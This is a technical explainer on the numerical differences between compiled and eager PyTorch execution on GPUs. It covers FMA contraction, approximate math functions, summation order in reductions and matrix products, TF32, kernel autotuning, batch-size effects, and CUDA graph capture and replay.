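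A softmax can also break without any FMA if it subtracts a maximum stored in bf16 from values recalculated in fp32, the mismatch described in the previous section. Between 512 and 1,024, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 4 apart, so the stored maximum can be off by up to 2. The largest exponential could then be e², about 7.4, instead of 1. According to the post, this mismatch can cause errors of any size in hand-written code, even with contraction off.

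A large difference at a softmax can also come from dropout, which sets randomly chosen values to zero during training, rather than from rounding. In the forum thread *Torch.compile _softmax in MultiheadAttention does not return same value as eager*, the outputs differed by as much as 0.43, and a tool that searches for the operation responsible for a mismatch flagged softmax. Another participant reproduced the difference and found that only the expected small mismatches remained after disabling dropout. The compiled and eager runs had probably dropped different values despite using the same random seed.

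### The proposal to turn contraction off

The forum post sums up its case as "FMA bad" and proposes turning contraction off for most kernels. It argues that this would protect PyTorch's own softmax, which runs in fp32, from the worst failures. A reply asks whether matrix multiplication could keep its FMAs and objects that the evidence counts against only one pattern, in which code chooses z based on the rounded product of x and y and then relies on an FMA returning 0 for x × y + z.

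The reply is right about the arithmetic. The square-root example above follows the same pattern, and outside that pattern an FMA normally makes x × y + z more accurate because it rounds once. But the softmax in every transformer contains this pattern, and the model's author cannot tell from the Python code whether the compiler will contract it into an FMA.

Triton still contracts by default, through the `enable_fp_fusion` option, and Inductor leaves this option on for the GPU kernels it generates. For CPU kernels, Inductor by default tells the C++ compiler not to contract.

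Turning off contraction on the GPU would not reproduce eager results either, because nvcc also contracts by default. Many eager kernels therefore use an FMA when a single PyTorch operator both multiplies and adds. To match them, Inductor has to use an FMA within those operators but not across operator boundaries.

### Division

On NVIDIA GPUs, the PTX instruction `div.rn.f32` returns the correctly rounded quotient that IEEE 754 requires, and nvcc uses it unless the programmer asks for faster division. Triton's ordinary division operator compiles to `div.full.f32`, which can have an error of up to 2 ulps according to NVIDIA's PTX manual. Triton programmers can call `div_rn` to get the correctly rounded quotient.

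In a 16-bit model, rounding usually removes the difference. Shifting a value by 2 fp32 ulps changes its bf16 rounding in only about one in 33,000 cases. The difference matters more when the next operation has a sharp threshold. A result of 2.9999998 for 9 ÷ 3 would be within the 2-ulp limit, but rounding it down to a whole number would give 2 instead of 3.

The same choice arises in compilers for other GPUs. Intel (2025) documents a compiler option, on by default, that enforces correctly rounded fp32 division. It explains that SYCL, a language for programming GPUs and other accelerators, does not follow the precision requirements of IEEE 754, and names PyTorch as an example of an affected application.

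### Exponentials and very small numbers

NVIDIA GPUs have an approximate instruction for powers of two, `ex2.approx.f32`, but none for powers of e. Triton's built-in exponential multiplies x by log₂(e), about 1.4427, and passes the product to this instruction. Rounding the product introduces an error that grows with the magnitude of x. For x = −80, the product is about −115.4, where fp32 numbers are 2⁻¹⁷ apart. Rounding can shift it by up to 2⁻¹⁸, which changes the result by up to 0.00026 per cent, or between 22 and 44 ulps.

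CUDA's fast exponential function, `__expf`, works the same way. NVIDIA's CUDA programming guide gives its maximum error as 2 ulps plus about 1.17 ulps for each unit of |x|, or 95 ulps at x = −80. The standard function, `expf`, stays within 2 ulps because it reduces x more carefully first. The difference is harmless in a softmax when x is near −80, because the softmax adds e⁻⁸⁰, about 10⁻³⁵, to a sum of at least 1.

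Exponentials this small are close to fp32's smallest positive normal number, 2⁻¹²⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸. Below that, fp32 has subnormal numbers (also called denormals), which reach down to 2⁻¹⁴⁹ but have fewer significant bits. Many GPU instructions have a faster variant that replaces subnormal inputs and results with zero. PTX marks these variants with `.ftz`, for "flush to zero".

For example, e⁻⁸⁸ is about 6 × 10⁻³⁹, which is subnormal. An ordinary exponential function returns approximately that number, while one that flushes subnormals to zero returns 0. If the program then takes the logarithm, it gets about −88 from the first result and minus infinity from the second. Inductor's `use_fast_math` setting, which is off by default, allows the flushing version in Triton kernels.

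Inductor can also fill in templates from GPU makers' libraries. By default, it turns on both fast math and flushing for AMD's Composable Kernel library but leaves fast math off for NVIDIA's CUTLASS. Inductor doesn't try either library by default for matrix multiplication, so these settings affect only users who add one of the libraries.

fp16 has a much higher threshold. Its normal range ends at 2⁻¹⁴, about 0.00006, and gradients are often smaller than that. On AMD's MI200 GPUs, the matrix instructions for fp16 and bf16 flush subnormal inputs and outputs to zero, while those for fp32 and fp64 do not. PyTorch warns that some models may fail to converge in fp16 training as a result. By default, its backward pass therefore uses an alternative that converts the fp16 inputs to bf16. This preserves the magnitude of tiny gradients, but it cuts every input from 11 significant bits to 8. The forward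 pass still uses the original instructions, so on these GPUs even eager execution treats the same fp16 number differently in the two passes.

### The choice of math library

Triton kernels call libdevice, NVIDIA's GPU math library, for functions such as the arctangent. NVIDIA's reference page for *__nv_atan*, the fp64 version, refers readers to the CUDA programming guide for accuracy. The guide gives a maximum error of 2 ulps for the fp32 version. Two implementations could both meet that limit and still differ by 4 ulps if one erred upwards and the other downwards.

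Triton ships its own copy of libdevice, while eager kernels contain the code that nvcc linked into the PyTorch release, so a call to the same function may run different code. CPUs use a different library. A Red Hat ticket about `ldexp`, which multiplies a number by a power of two, proposes that Inductor call libdevice on NVIDIA GPUs and the C++ standard library on CPUs. According to the ticket, Inductor's code already contains similar patterns for other math functions.

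Many of these library functions depend on FMAs. *Porting CUDA FFT to Mojo*, an account of reproducing CUDA's results bit for bit in another language, shows that CUDA's sine and cosine first subtract a multiple of π/2 from the input. The code splits π/2 into three constants of decreasing size and uses an FMA to subtract the corresponding multiple of each one. Rounding the product before subtracting could discard digits that matter when the input is close to a multiple of π/2. Turning off contraction would not affect these FMAs, because the library's code calls them explicitly.

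A compiler can also replace a function with a formula. Inductor has a setting for CPU kernels that calculates the hyperbolic tangent from an exponential, as 2 / (1 + e⁻²ˣ) − 1. For x = 10⁻⁸, the exponential rounds to 1 in fp32, so the formula returns 0, but the correct answer is almost exactly 10⁻⁸. The setting is off by default because of a reported problem.

In May 2026, PyTorch's developers changed how Inductor's GPU kernels compute the arctangent. According to the Jason vs the Noise blog post *PyTorch fixes a CUDA Inductor atan numerics edge case*, the change, pull request #183984, brings the fp32 result closer to eager's `atanf`. The developers also added a test for a mismatch that appeared when a program passed the arctangent to `special_psi`, the digamma function.

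The digamma function shows why an error of a few ulps mattered. It goes to infinity at 0 and at every negative whole number, and an arctangent passed to it can be very close to −1. Digamma is about −16.8 million at −1 + 2⁻²⁴ and about −8.4 million at the next fp32 number, −1 + 2⁻²³, so an error of one ulp in the arctangent can halve the final result.

### Optimizer updates in PyTorch 2.12

Most of the 2026 work on matching eager arithmetic concerns optimizers, the code that adjusts a model's weights after each training step. Adam and several other optimizers end with an operation that PyTorch calls `addcdiv`:

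result = input + value × (tensor1 / tensor2)

In Adam, the input is a weight, the value is the negative step size, and the quotient is a running average of the gradient divided by a measure of the gradient's typical size.

PyTorch (2026) announced with version 2.12 that Inductor now uses an FMA for `addcdiv` and matches eager CUDA execution bit for bit. Inductor had previously used separate multiplication and division instructions. Bitwise agreement also requires the division to round as it does in eager execution before the FMA uses the quotient. The generated kernel can still fuse `addcdiv` with other operations. Michael Lazos of Meta wrote the change for NVIDIA GPUs in pull request #174912, and Guangye Yu of Intel extended it to Intel GPUs in #176163.

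One such rounding rarely changes a given weight, but it changes many weights in a large model. Suppose a weight is near 0.1 and the step is near 0.0001. The gap between fp32 numbers is 1,024 times wider at the weight than at the step, so rounding the step first changes the sum only when the exact result lies very close to the midpoint between two adjacent fp32 numbers. If rounding errors are evenly spread, this happens about once in 4,096 updates. In a model with a billion such weights, about 244,000 would differ by one ulp after a single step, and the next step would start from those weights.

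Weight decay, which adds a small multiple of each weight to its gradient, needed the same fix. According to the pull-request text in Mobrief's *[inductor] Add FMA lowering for add-with-alpha on CUDA* (2026), eager CUDA calculates a + alpha × b with an FMA, while Triton multiplied and added separately. Triton's default permits contraction, but it doesn't guarantee that the compiler will use an FMA, or that the FMA will contain the same product as in eager execution. With pull request #175838, Inductor writes the FMA explicitly.

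The release notes for PyTorch 2.12 list a similar change to `lerp` (#176804), which Adam uses to update its running averages. `lerp` computes the number a fraction w of the way from a to b, which can be written as a + w × (b − a) or b − (1 − w) × (b − a). The two formulas are algebraically equal but can round differently, so a compiler has to use the same one as eager execution to match its results.

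According to PyTorch's announcement, users with "optimizer-heavy training loops" get compiled speed without losing numerical reproducibility. That holds for the operations the developers have matched. But the gradients that enter the optimizer come from matrix multiplications and reductions. If those differ in the last digit, even an exact `addcdiv` will carry the difference into the weights.

Each of these repairs also applies to only one code generator. PyTorch 2.13 added a prototype second path to Inductor that generates some important GPU operations through NVIDIA's CuTeDSL instead of Triton. An FMA added to the Triton path does not automatically appear in the CuTeDSL path.

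## Summation order and kernel choice in reductions and matrix multiplication

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of long sums. A single element of a matrix product in a language model may be the sum of 4,096 products. Eager and compiled programs can get different totals from the same fp32 numbers because they add them in different orders.

### How a GPU adds a long list of numbers

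A GPU divides a long sum among its threads. Each thread adds up the numbers in its own registers, neighbouring threads combine their totals, and groups of threads combine theirs through a small shared memory. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) represents these additions as a tree in which each branching point is one floating-point addition. The GPU splits a very long sum across several blocks of threads and adds their partial sums in a last step. The block size and the number of splits therefore determine the shape of the tree, and so which intermediate sums are rounded.

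The fp32 numbers 2²⁴ (16,777,216), 1, 1 and 1 are enough to show the effect of summation order. Between 2²⁴ and 2²⁵, neighbouring fp32 numbers are 2 apart, so 2²⁴ + 1 (16,777,217) lies halfway between two of them and rounds down to 16,777,216.

| Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|
| Left to right: ((2²⁴ + 1) + 1) + 1 | 16,777,216 |
| In pairs: (2²⁴ + 1) + (1 + 1) | 16,777,218 |
| Small numbers first: 2²⁴ + ((1 + 1) + 1) | 16,777,220 |

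The exact total, 16,777,219, is halfway between two representable values and rounds to 16,777,220, so only the last order gives the correctly rounded answer. If the program then subtracts 2²⁴, the three orders give 0, 2 and 4.

Block size also affects the result. Suppose 4,095 ones follow the 2²⁴, and each block adds its numbers from left to right. Four blocks of 1,024 numbers give 16,780,288, sixteen blocks of 256 give 16,781,056, and the exact total is 16,781,311. Shorter blocks lose less here because the program adds fewer ones individually to 2²⁴. When a program adds 4,096 numbers one after another, a number can go through up to 4,095 roundings. Adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, reduces this to 12.

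A fixed summation order makes a kernel repeatable, but two kernels with different fixed orders can still give different results, as *CertiSum* (2026) points out. An accumulator wide enough to hold the sum without intermediate rounding avoids this by returning the correctly rounded total in any order, but ordinary GPU kernels don't use one.

Most GPU kernels for reductions and matrix multiplication add numbers in a fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes the common belief that language models give varying answers because GPU threads finish in an unpredictable order. In its example, multiplying the same two bf16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gives the same bits each time.

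### Row reductions in Inductor

When Inductor sums the rows of an array, its kernel normally loads a row of up to 1,024 numbers all at once. For a longer row, it loads one block at a time, keeps a running total for each position in the block, and adds those totals together at the end. The block size therefore determines which numbers share a running total. For example, the numbers at positions 0, 1,024 and 2,048 share one when the block size is 1,024, but increasing the block size to 2,048 moves the number at position 1,024 to a different total.

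If an array has only a few long rows, assigning one block of threads to each row would leave most of the GPU idle. Inductor then splits each row, which *A small inductor optimization ablation study* describes as a performance optimisation. In *What is the split strategy for large-dimensional reduction operations*, a developer compiled a program that took the maximum of each of 16 rows of 1,048,576 numbers, and found two kernels. The first left about 256 partial results per row, and the second combined them. Splitting doesn't change a maximum, because taking one involves no rounding, but it can change a sum.

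Whether Inductor splits a row depends on the GPU. In PyTorch 2.6, it left a row of adjacent numbers whole if the row had at most 8,192 elements, or if there were at least twice as many rows as multiprocessors, the units that run a GPU's blocks of threads. An A100 has 108 multiprocessors and the standard H100 has 132. Given 240 rows of 16,384 numbers, Inductor would therefore keep each row whole on an A100 but split it in two on an H100. With 264 rows, it would keep them whole on both.

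Newer PyTorch code raises the limit of 8,192 to 524,288 on NVIDIA's latest GPUs, following speed tests on a GB200. Inductor would therefore sum a list of 100,000 numbers in 13 parts on an H100 but in one part on a GB200. PyTorch's developers describe the splitting rules as close to those of eager mode, but an eager kernel that splits the list at slightly different places still groups the additions differently.

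### Variance in one pass

Layer normalisation needs the mean and variance of each row. The obvious method calculates the mean, then reads the row again to average the squared distances from the mean. A program can avoid the second reading by summing the numbers and their squares in the same pass, then subtracting the square of the mean from the mean of the squares. This can fail badly in fp32. For 4,096, 4,097 and 4,098, the mean of the squares rounds to 16,785,410 and the square of the mean to 16,785,408. The calculated variance is 2, three times the correct value of 2/3.

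Welford's method also reads the data once but avoids subtracting two huge numbers. It keeps a count n, a mean and a sum of squared distances M. For each new number x, it updates them as follows:

new mean = old mean + (x − old mean) / n

new M = old M + (x − old mean) × (x − new mean)

For the three numbers above, M ends at exactly 2, and dividing by 3 gives a variance of 2/3. Threads that process different parts of a row can merge their results. If d is the difference between the means of two parts with n₁ and n₂ numbers, the merged M is M₁ + M₂ + d² × n₁ × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂).

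Both eager PyTorch and Inductor compute variance with Welford's method, so a compiled variance rarely loses precision to cancellation as the sum-of-squares formula does. But they may divide a row among threads differently and merge the partial results in a different order. For short rows already held in registers, Inductor instead computes the mean first and then the squared deviations, because the second pass doesn't have to read the row from memory again. These differences usually affect only the last digits.

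### Softmax and attention with a running maximum

A standard softmax also reads each row more than once, because it needs the largest score before it can calculate the exponentials. Inductor can instead find the maximum and the sum together, block by block. It keeps the largest score so far, m, and the sum of exponentials relative to it, s. For each new block of scores x:

m′ = max(m, largest x in the block)

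s′ = s × e^(m − m′) + the sum of e^(x − m′) over the block

Whenever the maximum rises, the kernel scales down the old sum to match. In a test described in PyTorch's *online softmax*, this reduced the time for a large softmax from 8.07 to 6.23 milliseconds. Eager mode took about 6.6 milliseconds.

The extra scaling also introduces rounding error. If the maximum rises from 0 to 1 and then to 2, a term from the first block is multiplied by e⁻¹ twice, where the standard method would use e⁻² once. In fp32, the product of two correctly rounded copies of e⁻¹ is one ulp larger than the correctly rounded e⁻². A difference this small will often be lost to rounding when larger terms are added to the sum.

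Attention uses the same update. It takes a softmax over scores and uses the results as weights for a set of value vectors v, so the kernel also keeps a running output, o:

o′ = o × e^(m − m′) + the sum of e^(x − m′) × v over the block

At the end it divides o by s. FlashAttention and similar kernels usually round the exponentials to bf16 before multiplying them by the values, which makes block boundaries matter more. If a score of 0 and a later score of 1 fall in the same block, the kernel calculates e⁻¹ for the first score and rounds it to 0.3671875. If the first score is in an earlier block, its exponential is 1, which bf16 can represent exactly, and the kernel later scales it in fp32 to 0.3678794. The two weights differ by about 0.2 per cent.

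Eager and compiled models can both compute attention blockwise, because PyTorch's built-in attention function can call the same FlashAttention kernel in either mode. Compilation is more likely to change the output if the model's author wrote attention as separate operations, which Inductor may fuse or replace with the built-in function. Even in eager mode, PyTorch does not guarantee that the built-in function's backends will match one another, since each accumulates in its own order.

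### Matrix products and the summed dimension

Each element of a matrix product is the sum of K products, where K is the length of the row and column being multiplied. A GPU kernel divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles, assigns a block of threads to each tile and works through the K products in steps. On modern GPUs, special circuits called tensor cores carry out each step.

A tensor core performs several additions before it rounds. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) presents a software model that reproduces the output of several NVIDIA GPUs bit for bit. On an A100, the smallest unit adds eight bf16 products to a running fp32 total at once. It aligns all nine numbers to the largest, drops the bits outside a 26-bit window, adds what remains and truncates the sum to fp32. Suppose the running total is 2²⁴ and three of the products are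 1. Adding all three in one step gives 16,777,218, but adding them in three separate steps leaves the total at 16,777,216 because the unit truncates each 1 away.

A matrix multiplication may have too few output tiles to fill the GPU. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 1,024 × 1,024 output is divided into 64 tiles of 128 × 128, which would leave about half of an H100's multiprocessors without work. A "split-K" kernel divides the sum for each tile between two or more blocks of threads and adds their partial sums afterwards. A variant called stream-K splits different tiles at different points, so even an input's position in the batch can affect its result.

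The format of the partial sums also affects the result. On some GPUs, PyTorch lets the library truncate some partial sums to 16 bits for speed, and it allows this by default for bf16. If the two halves of a sum are 257 and −256, a kernel that keeps them in fp32 returns 1, while a kernel that first stores both in bf16 rounds 257 to 256 and returns 0. Users can forbid only the 16-bit partial sums, or forbid split-K as well.

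Two matrix multiplication kernels with different tile sizes can produce the same bits if neither splits K and both use the same tensor-core instruction in the same sequence. According to *Detent* (2026), which describes a system for making language-model servers repeatable, matching kernels can be identified only by measurement, not from the source code.

### TF32

TensorFloat-32 (TF32) speeds up matrix products by reducing the precision of their inputs. NVIDIA GPUs since the Ampere generation of 2020 can run fp32 multiplications on tensor cores that read only the first 10 mantissa bits (the bits stored after the leading 1) of each input. TF32 therefore has 11 significant bits, like fp16, but covers the range of fp32. The arrays remain in fp32, so their data type doesn't show whether TF32 was used.

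TF32 keeps 11 significant bits of each input. Because 4,097 needs 13, truncating it to TF32 gives 4,096, so multiplying a matrix that contains 4,097 by the identity matrix can change that entry. Truncation can cause a relative error of almost 2⁻¹⁰, or 0.1 per cent, in an input, which is about 16,000 times the largest relative error from rounding to fp32. A mismatch caused by TF32 is therefore usually much larger than one caused by summation order.

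By default, PyTorch turns TF32 off for matrix multiplications and on for convolutions. Its documentation recommends TF32 for matrix multiplications if a network does not need full fp32 precision, and reports that most networks converge as well with TF32 as with fp32. Setting `fp32_precision` to "ieee" for both operations turns TF32 off. AMD's MI300 has its own version of TF32, which rounds down during accumulation and so gives results a small negative bias that NVIDIA's version does not.

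In *Discrepancies Between Compiled and Non-Compiled Models with Convolutional Layers in PyTorch*, a user reported that only convolutional models disagreed. The posted script never moves the model or its inputs to the GPU, so TF32 cannot explain what it measures, even though PyTorch allows TF32 in convolutions by default and the user mentioned an RTX 3080, which supports it. A PyTorch developer ran the script on a machine with an H100 and found no discrepancies.

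### Choosing a kernel by speed

By default, Inductor leaves ordinary matrix products to the vendor's library, as eager execution does. With "max-autotune" turned on, it can generate alternatives. PyTorch's *Generating State-of-the-Art GEMMs with TorchInductor’s CuteDSL backend* describes the procedure. Inductor checks which enabled backends support the shape and format of the product, collects candidate kernels with different tile sizes and other settings, times them on the GPU and keeps the fastest. It compares only speed, so the chosen kernel may add terms in a different order from the library's.

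The timings of candidate kernels can be very close. In a ranking that a developer posted in *Questions about Inductor code generation for gemm on Nvidia device*, two generated Triton kernels came first and second, 4.5 percentage points apart in relative speed, and the library's matrix multiplication tied for third with another Triton kernel. When timings are this close, a little noise can change the order. drisspg adds that another job on the same GPU can slow one candidate during its test, so that a different one ranks first.

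Inductor caches its choice, so later compilations on the same machine can skip the timing. A second machine with an empty cache will run its own tests, so the two may use different arithmetic even if their GPUs and software are identical. The number of candidates is also growing. PyTorch 2.14 introduced NVGEMM, a backend that uses NVIDIA's collection of matrix kernels and by default times the five that a performance model ranks highest.

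Timing tests can also change the results of operations other than matrix products. PyTorch's documentation for *torch.use_deterministic_algorithms* lists the tests that Inductor skips in deterministic mode for this reason. They include tests of whether to pad a matrix to a more convenient size, which template to use for a convolution or attention, and which block sizes to use in a reduction. PyTorch's developers describe reductions as "very sensitive" to block sizes.

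They also checked whether timing alone could change a model's results. PyTorch's *verify determinism with inductor benchmark script* ran each model in fp32 and saved the results, then ran it again with distorted timing measurements so that Inductor would choose other kernels. The results changed for two language models, BertForMaskedLM and GoogleFnet, but not for a third, DistilGPT2. This didn't surprise the developers, since adding numbers in a different order does not always change the rounded total. The script did not turn on max-autotune, so Inductor's default timing was enough to cause the changes.

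drisspg traced a similar case to a single reduction. With randomly chosen kernel settings, the gradients of the queries and keys in a compiled attention layer changed from run to run, while the gradient of the values did not. The main attention kernel was using the same settings each time. The difference came from a small preparatory kernel that sums the products of the layer's outputs and their gradients. Its result feeds the first two gradients but not the third.

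### A diffusion transformer on different machines

The forum report of an image generator whose images matched across machines only in eager mode may be a practical case of these effects. The model was a diffusion transformer, which generates images by removing noise in many steps. The user ran it in late 2024, in bf16 on NVIDIA L20 GPUs, with a development version of PyTorch 2.6. Images from the compiled model did not match in either the default mode or max-autotune.

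According to *Inconsistent Results with torch.compile on Identical Environments and GPUs*, the user had already set an option that makes compiled code draw random numbers the same way as eager code, so different random noise is a less likely explanation, though still a possible one. The machines may have chosen different kernels. The developers' later test with distorted timings shows that this can happen even without max-autotune.

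A respondent asked how large the differences were and whether either compiled result matched eager mode, but the user didn't answer. Nobody ran a controlled test, such as comparing the generated kernels or copying one machine's cache to the other.

### Why input shape and batch size change the result

Eager PyTorch has no compiler to time kernels, but it still uses different kernels for different matrix products. The vendor's library chooses a kernel based on the shapes and formats of the inputs. At a batch size of 1, the fastest kernels often don't use tensor cores, and at slightly larger batch sizes the library may split the sum along K. Adding inputs to a batch can therefore change the order in which the library sums the products for the original input.

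A Thinking Machines Lab program, run in eager mode, multiplies a matrix of 2,048 rows by a second matrix and takes the first row of the result. It then multiplies the first row alone by the same second matrix. The two answers differ by 1,669.25 in at least one element. The inputs exaggerate the effect because they run evenly from −1,000 to 1,000 and the products largely cancel. Partial sums reach about a billion, where fp32 numbers are 64 apart, so the difference is about 26 times that spacing.

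Cankaya tested language models with ordinary inference software on several types of NVIDIA GPU. When the GPU type, software versions, number format and batch size were fixed, the outputs were bit-identical across repeated runs and across different cards of the same type. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, which used a kernel in which threads could add to a shared total in any order. Adding other texts to a batch generally changed the numbers for the first text, but what those other texts said made no difference.

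The effect did not grow steadily with batch size. When the model was reading a prompt, the differences between batch sizes disappeared for texts above roughly 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), probably because the matrix products were large enough that the library used one kind of kernel for all of them. When the model was generating text one token at a time, neighbouring batch sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave identical results, but less often as the text grew longer. Cankaya ranked batch size among the smaller causes of difference, below number format, attention kernel and GPU model.

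In attention, the order of addition also depends on the shape of the input. While generating text, a model has one new query to compare with thousands of stored keys, so kernels often split the keys among several blocks of threads. According to *Detent*, FlashAttention-3 sets both the number of splits and the width of its tiles based on the batch. The order can also depend on how a server divides up a text. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a kernel processes 128 keys in four blocks of 32 keys. If 80 of the keys are already in memory and the kernel handles the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second, which changes the order of addition.

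Some kernels sum in the same order for every batch size, but they are somewhat slower. *CoRun* (2026) explains why with batches of one and four. A single row must be split to keep the GPU busy, while four rows already provide enough work, so a fixed splitting rule wastes capacity in one case or the other. Padding a batch to a size for which the server has recorded a CUDA graph also changes the batch's shape, which can change the kernel used.

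torch.compile can make results more or less dependent on batch size. If Inductor compiles separately for each size, it may choose a different kernel each time. If it treats the size as variable, as it does in the serving program vLLM, it can use one generated kernel for many sizes, tuned for a batch size that the user supplies as a hint. Such a kernel may keep the same order of addition where the eager library would switch. A compiled model can then match eager execution bit for bit at one batch size and differ from it at the next, so a comparison at a single size can miss the difference.

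## CUDA graph capture and replay

A CUDA graph changes only how the CPU launches kernels, whereas fusion, instruction choice and summation order change the arithmetic inside them. *GraCE* (Ghosh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) reports that launching one kernel takes 5 to 10 microseconds, while many kernels now run for only a few microseconds. In one part of the image generator DALL-E 2, more than 740 kernels needed 3.4 milliseconds of GPU time on an H100, but the computation took 14 milliseconds because the GPU kept waiting for the CPU. With a CUDA graph, the CPU starts the whole sequence in a single launch.

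Turning on CUDA graphs sometimes changes the outputs, almost always because the graph contains different kernels from the eager run or because its kernels read different data.

### What capture records and replay skips

PyTorch records CUDA graphs by stream capture. A stream is a queue of GPU work. During capture, the Python program runs as usual, but CUDA records the work submitted to the stream instead of executing it. On replay, the GPU executes the recorded work without rerunning the Python code.

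| Part of the program | On replay |
|---|---|
| Choice of kernel, number of blocks and threads | Same as at capture |
| Addresses of input and output arrays | Same as at capture, but kernels read whatever the arrays now contain |
| Numbers passed directly to a kernel, such as an exponent | Same as at capture |
| Python conditions, counters and print statements | Skipped |

To run a graph on new data, a program copies the data into the original input array and replays the graph. NVIDIA's *PyTorch CUDA Graph Integration* explains that PyTorch sets aside a private pool of memory for each capture so that eager code can't use the addresses where the graph stores its intermediate results. Before capture, the program has to run the model at least three times to finish memory allocation and one-time setup.

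### Why replay alone changes no rounding

For cos(log₂(x)), replaying a CUDA graph gives the same result as launching its kernels directly, whether the graph contains the two eager kernels or the fused kernel. The GPU executes the same machine instructions with the same number of threads on the same data, so it rounds at the same places. The CUDA driver can schedule recorded kernels more efficiently, but it does not merge them or rewrite their arithmetic.

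This holds only for deterministic kernels. Two replays of a nondeterministic kernel can differ from each other, just as two eager runs can.

### Padding to captured batch sizes

A CUDA graph works for one set of array shapes. A server receives batches of many sizes, so it records graphs for some sizes and pads other batches to fit. *Piecewise CUDA Graph* describes how SGLang, a program for serving language models, finds the smallest recorded size that can hold the batch, fills the spare places with zeros, replays the graph and cuts the output back to the real number of tokens. According to vLLM's *CUDA Graphs*, vLLM also picks the smallest graph that can hold the batch, and runs the batch without a graph if none is large enough.

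Suppose a server has recorded graphs for 1, 2, 4 and 8 requests, and five requests arrive. It pads the batch with three rows of zeros and replays the graph for eight. The zeros don't enter the sums for the real requests, because a matrix product calculates each row separately. But the graph contains matrix kernels selected for eight rows, which may add the products in a different order from the kernels that eager execution would use for five. When one request finishes, the server runs the other four with the graph for four, so the arithmetic can change in the middle of an answer.

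Padding can also remove numerical differences between batch sizes. Batches of five, six, seven and eight requests, padded to the same size, all replay the same matrix kernels, whereas the library might otherwise choose different ones for each size. Within that range, a request's matrix products no longer depend on the number of other requests in the batch.

Padding can change the result of operations that combine different rows. If five requests each contribute the number 2 to an average over the batch, the correct average is 2, but the average over eight places, three of them padded with zeros, is 1.25. Language models rarely combine requests this way when they generate text, but batch normalisation combines examples across the batch during training.

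vLLM can compile kernels for particular batch sizes as well, and vLLM's code rejects any size that padding would change. With the graphs above, a kernel compiled for exactly five requests would never run.

The attention kernel can depend on the kind of batch. vLLM distinguishes "decode" batches, in which every request normally adds one token, from mixed batches, which include requests whose prompts are still being processed. By default, it records the whole model in a CUDA graph for decode batches. For mixed batches, it leaves attention out of the graphs and records the parts of the model between attention operations. In FULL mode, it records graphs only for mixed batches and reuses them for decode batches of the same size. vLLM's Triton attention backend has different kernels for the two kinds of batch, so in FULL mode a decode batch would run with the mixed-batch kernel. vLLM prefers the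 default mode for this backend. FlashAttention 3 doesn't have this problem because it uses one routine for both kinds.

vLLM records its CUDA graphs without real requests, so it fills in a made-up description of the batch, including the largest number of new tokens per request, to make the attention library launch the intended kernels. Replaying the graph runs those same kernels, whatever requests arrive later.

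If outputs change after a user turns on piecewise graphs, the compiler may also be a cause, because vLLM's piecewise mode requires torch.compile and SGLang's version wraps the model in it. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes an alternative, the "breakable" CUDA graph, which runs some operations eagerly and doesn't need a compiler. It also describes recording the whole prompt-processing stage, which requires padding there too.

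torch.compile's own CUDA graph support, the "reduce-overhead" mode, doesn't pad batches. It records a new graph when a new shape arrives, so the kernels suit the actual batch.

### Matrix libraries and code that detects capture

On NVIDIA GPUs, PyTorch usually computes matrix products with cuBLAS. According to NVIDIA's documentation, a given version of cuBLAS produces bitwise identical results on every run on GPUs with the same architecture and the same number of multiprocessors, but this is guaranteed only while a single stream is active. With several active streams, cuBLAS may use a different implementation because of how it assigns workspace, the scratch memory where a kernel can keep partial results.

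PyTorch captures CUDA graphs on a separate stream. Switching cuBLAS to another stream resets it to its default workspace, and during capture cuBLAS may add its own memory allocations to the graph. If an eager run and a capture have different amounts of workspace, cuBLAS could choose different algorithms for the same matrices. NVIDIA does not say that capture by itself changes the algorithm, so this possibility needs testing. Setting the environment variable `CUBLAS_WORKSPACE_CONFIG` to `:4096:8` before both runs fixes the workspace configuration and makes cuBLAS deterministic even with several streams.

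Some code checks whether a capture is in progress and behaves differently if so. NVIDIA's *Numerical Errors*, a guide to wrong results from CUDA graphs, gives an example that adds two numbers and flips the sign of the sum only during capture. The eager runs return 0, 1 and 2, and the replays return −3, −4 and −5. The guide also warns against code that converts an output to fp16 only during capture. That error would be harder to notice than a flipped sign because it would look like an ordinary rounding difference.

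### Frozen numbers and stale addresses

Most of NVIDIA's examples involve a value that the program changes after capture without any effect on the replay.

| Change after capture | Correct result | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| The exponent of 2 goes from 3 to 4 | 16 | 8 |
| The exponent of 2 goes from 3 to 5 | 32 | 8 |
| A weight multiplied by 1 goes from 1 to 2 | 2 | 1 |

In the first two rows, the exponent is a Python number. PyTorch passed 3 to the kernel at capture, and the graph passes 3 on every replay.

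The weight in the last row is an fp32 array that the program updates in place. Replays would normally use the updated values, but autocast, PyTorch's tool for mixed precision, converts the weight to fp16 once and caches the copy. The program made this copy before capture, so the graph reads the copy instead of the weight. When the autocast block ends, PyTorch may also reuse the copy's memory for another array, and the graph would then read unrelated data. Turning off autocast's cache or putting the whole autocast block inside the capture solves this, because the graph then repeats the conversion on each replay.

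In real training, a stale weight can look like a rounding difference. If a weight near 0.1 changes by 0.0001 in one step, the old copy is off by 0.1 per cent, which is less than the largest relative error from rounding to bf16. The stale copy's error grows as training continues, whereas the rounding error of a single conversion stays within that limit.

NVIDIA's *Handling Dynamic Patterns* shows the same problem in the Adam optimizer, whose standard version stores the learning rate and step number as ordinary Python numbers. Adam divides its running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient by 1 − 0.9ᵗ and 1 − 0.999ᵗ, where t is the step number, and then divides the first result by the square root of the second. Both divisors approach 1 as t grows, but a graph captured at step 1 would keep dividing by 0.1 and 0.001. Late in training, each update would be 10/√1,000, or about 32 per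 cent, of its proper size, and PyTorch would give no warning. Versions of Adam designed for capture keep the learning rate and step number in GPU memory.

PyTorch's GPU generator calculates random numbers from a seed and an offset, which is a position in the random sequence. If a graph froze both values, dropout would set the same elements to zero on every replay. PyTorch therefore keeps the seed and offset in GPU memory during capture and advances the offset before each replay. It does this automatically for its default generator, but a program that uses its own generator has to register it with the graph.

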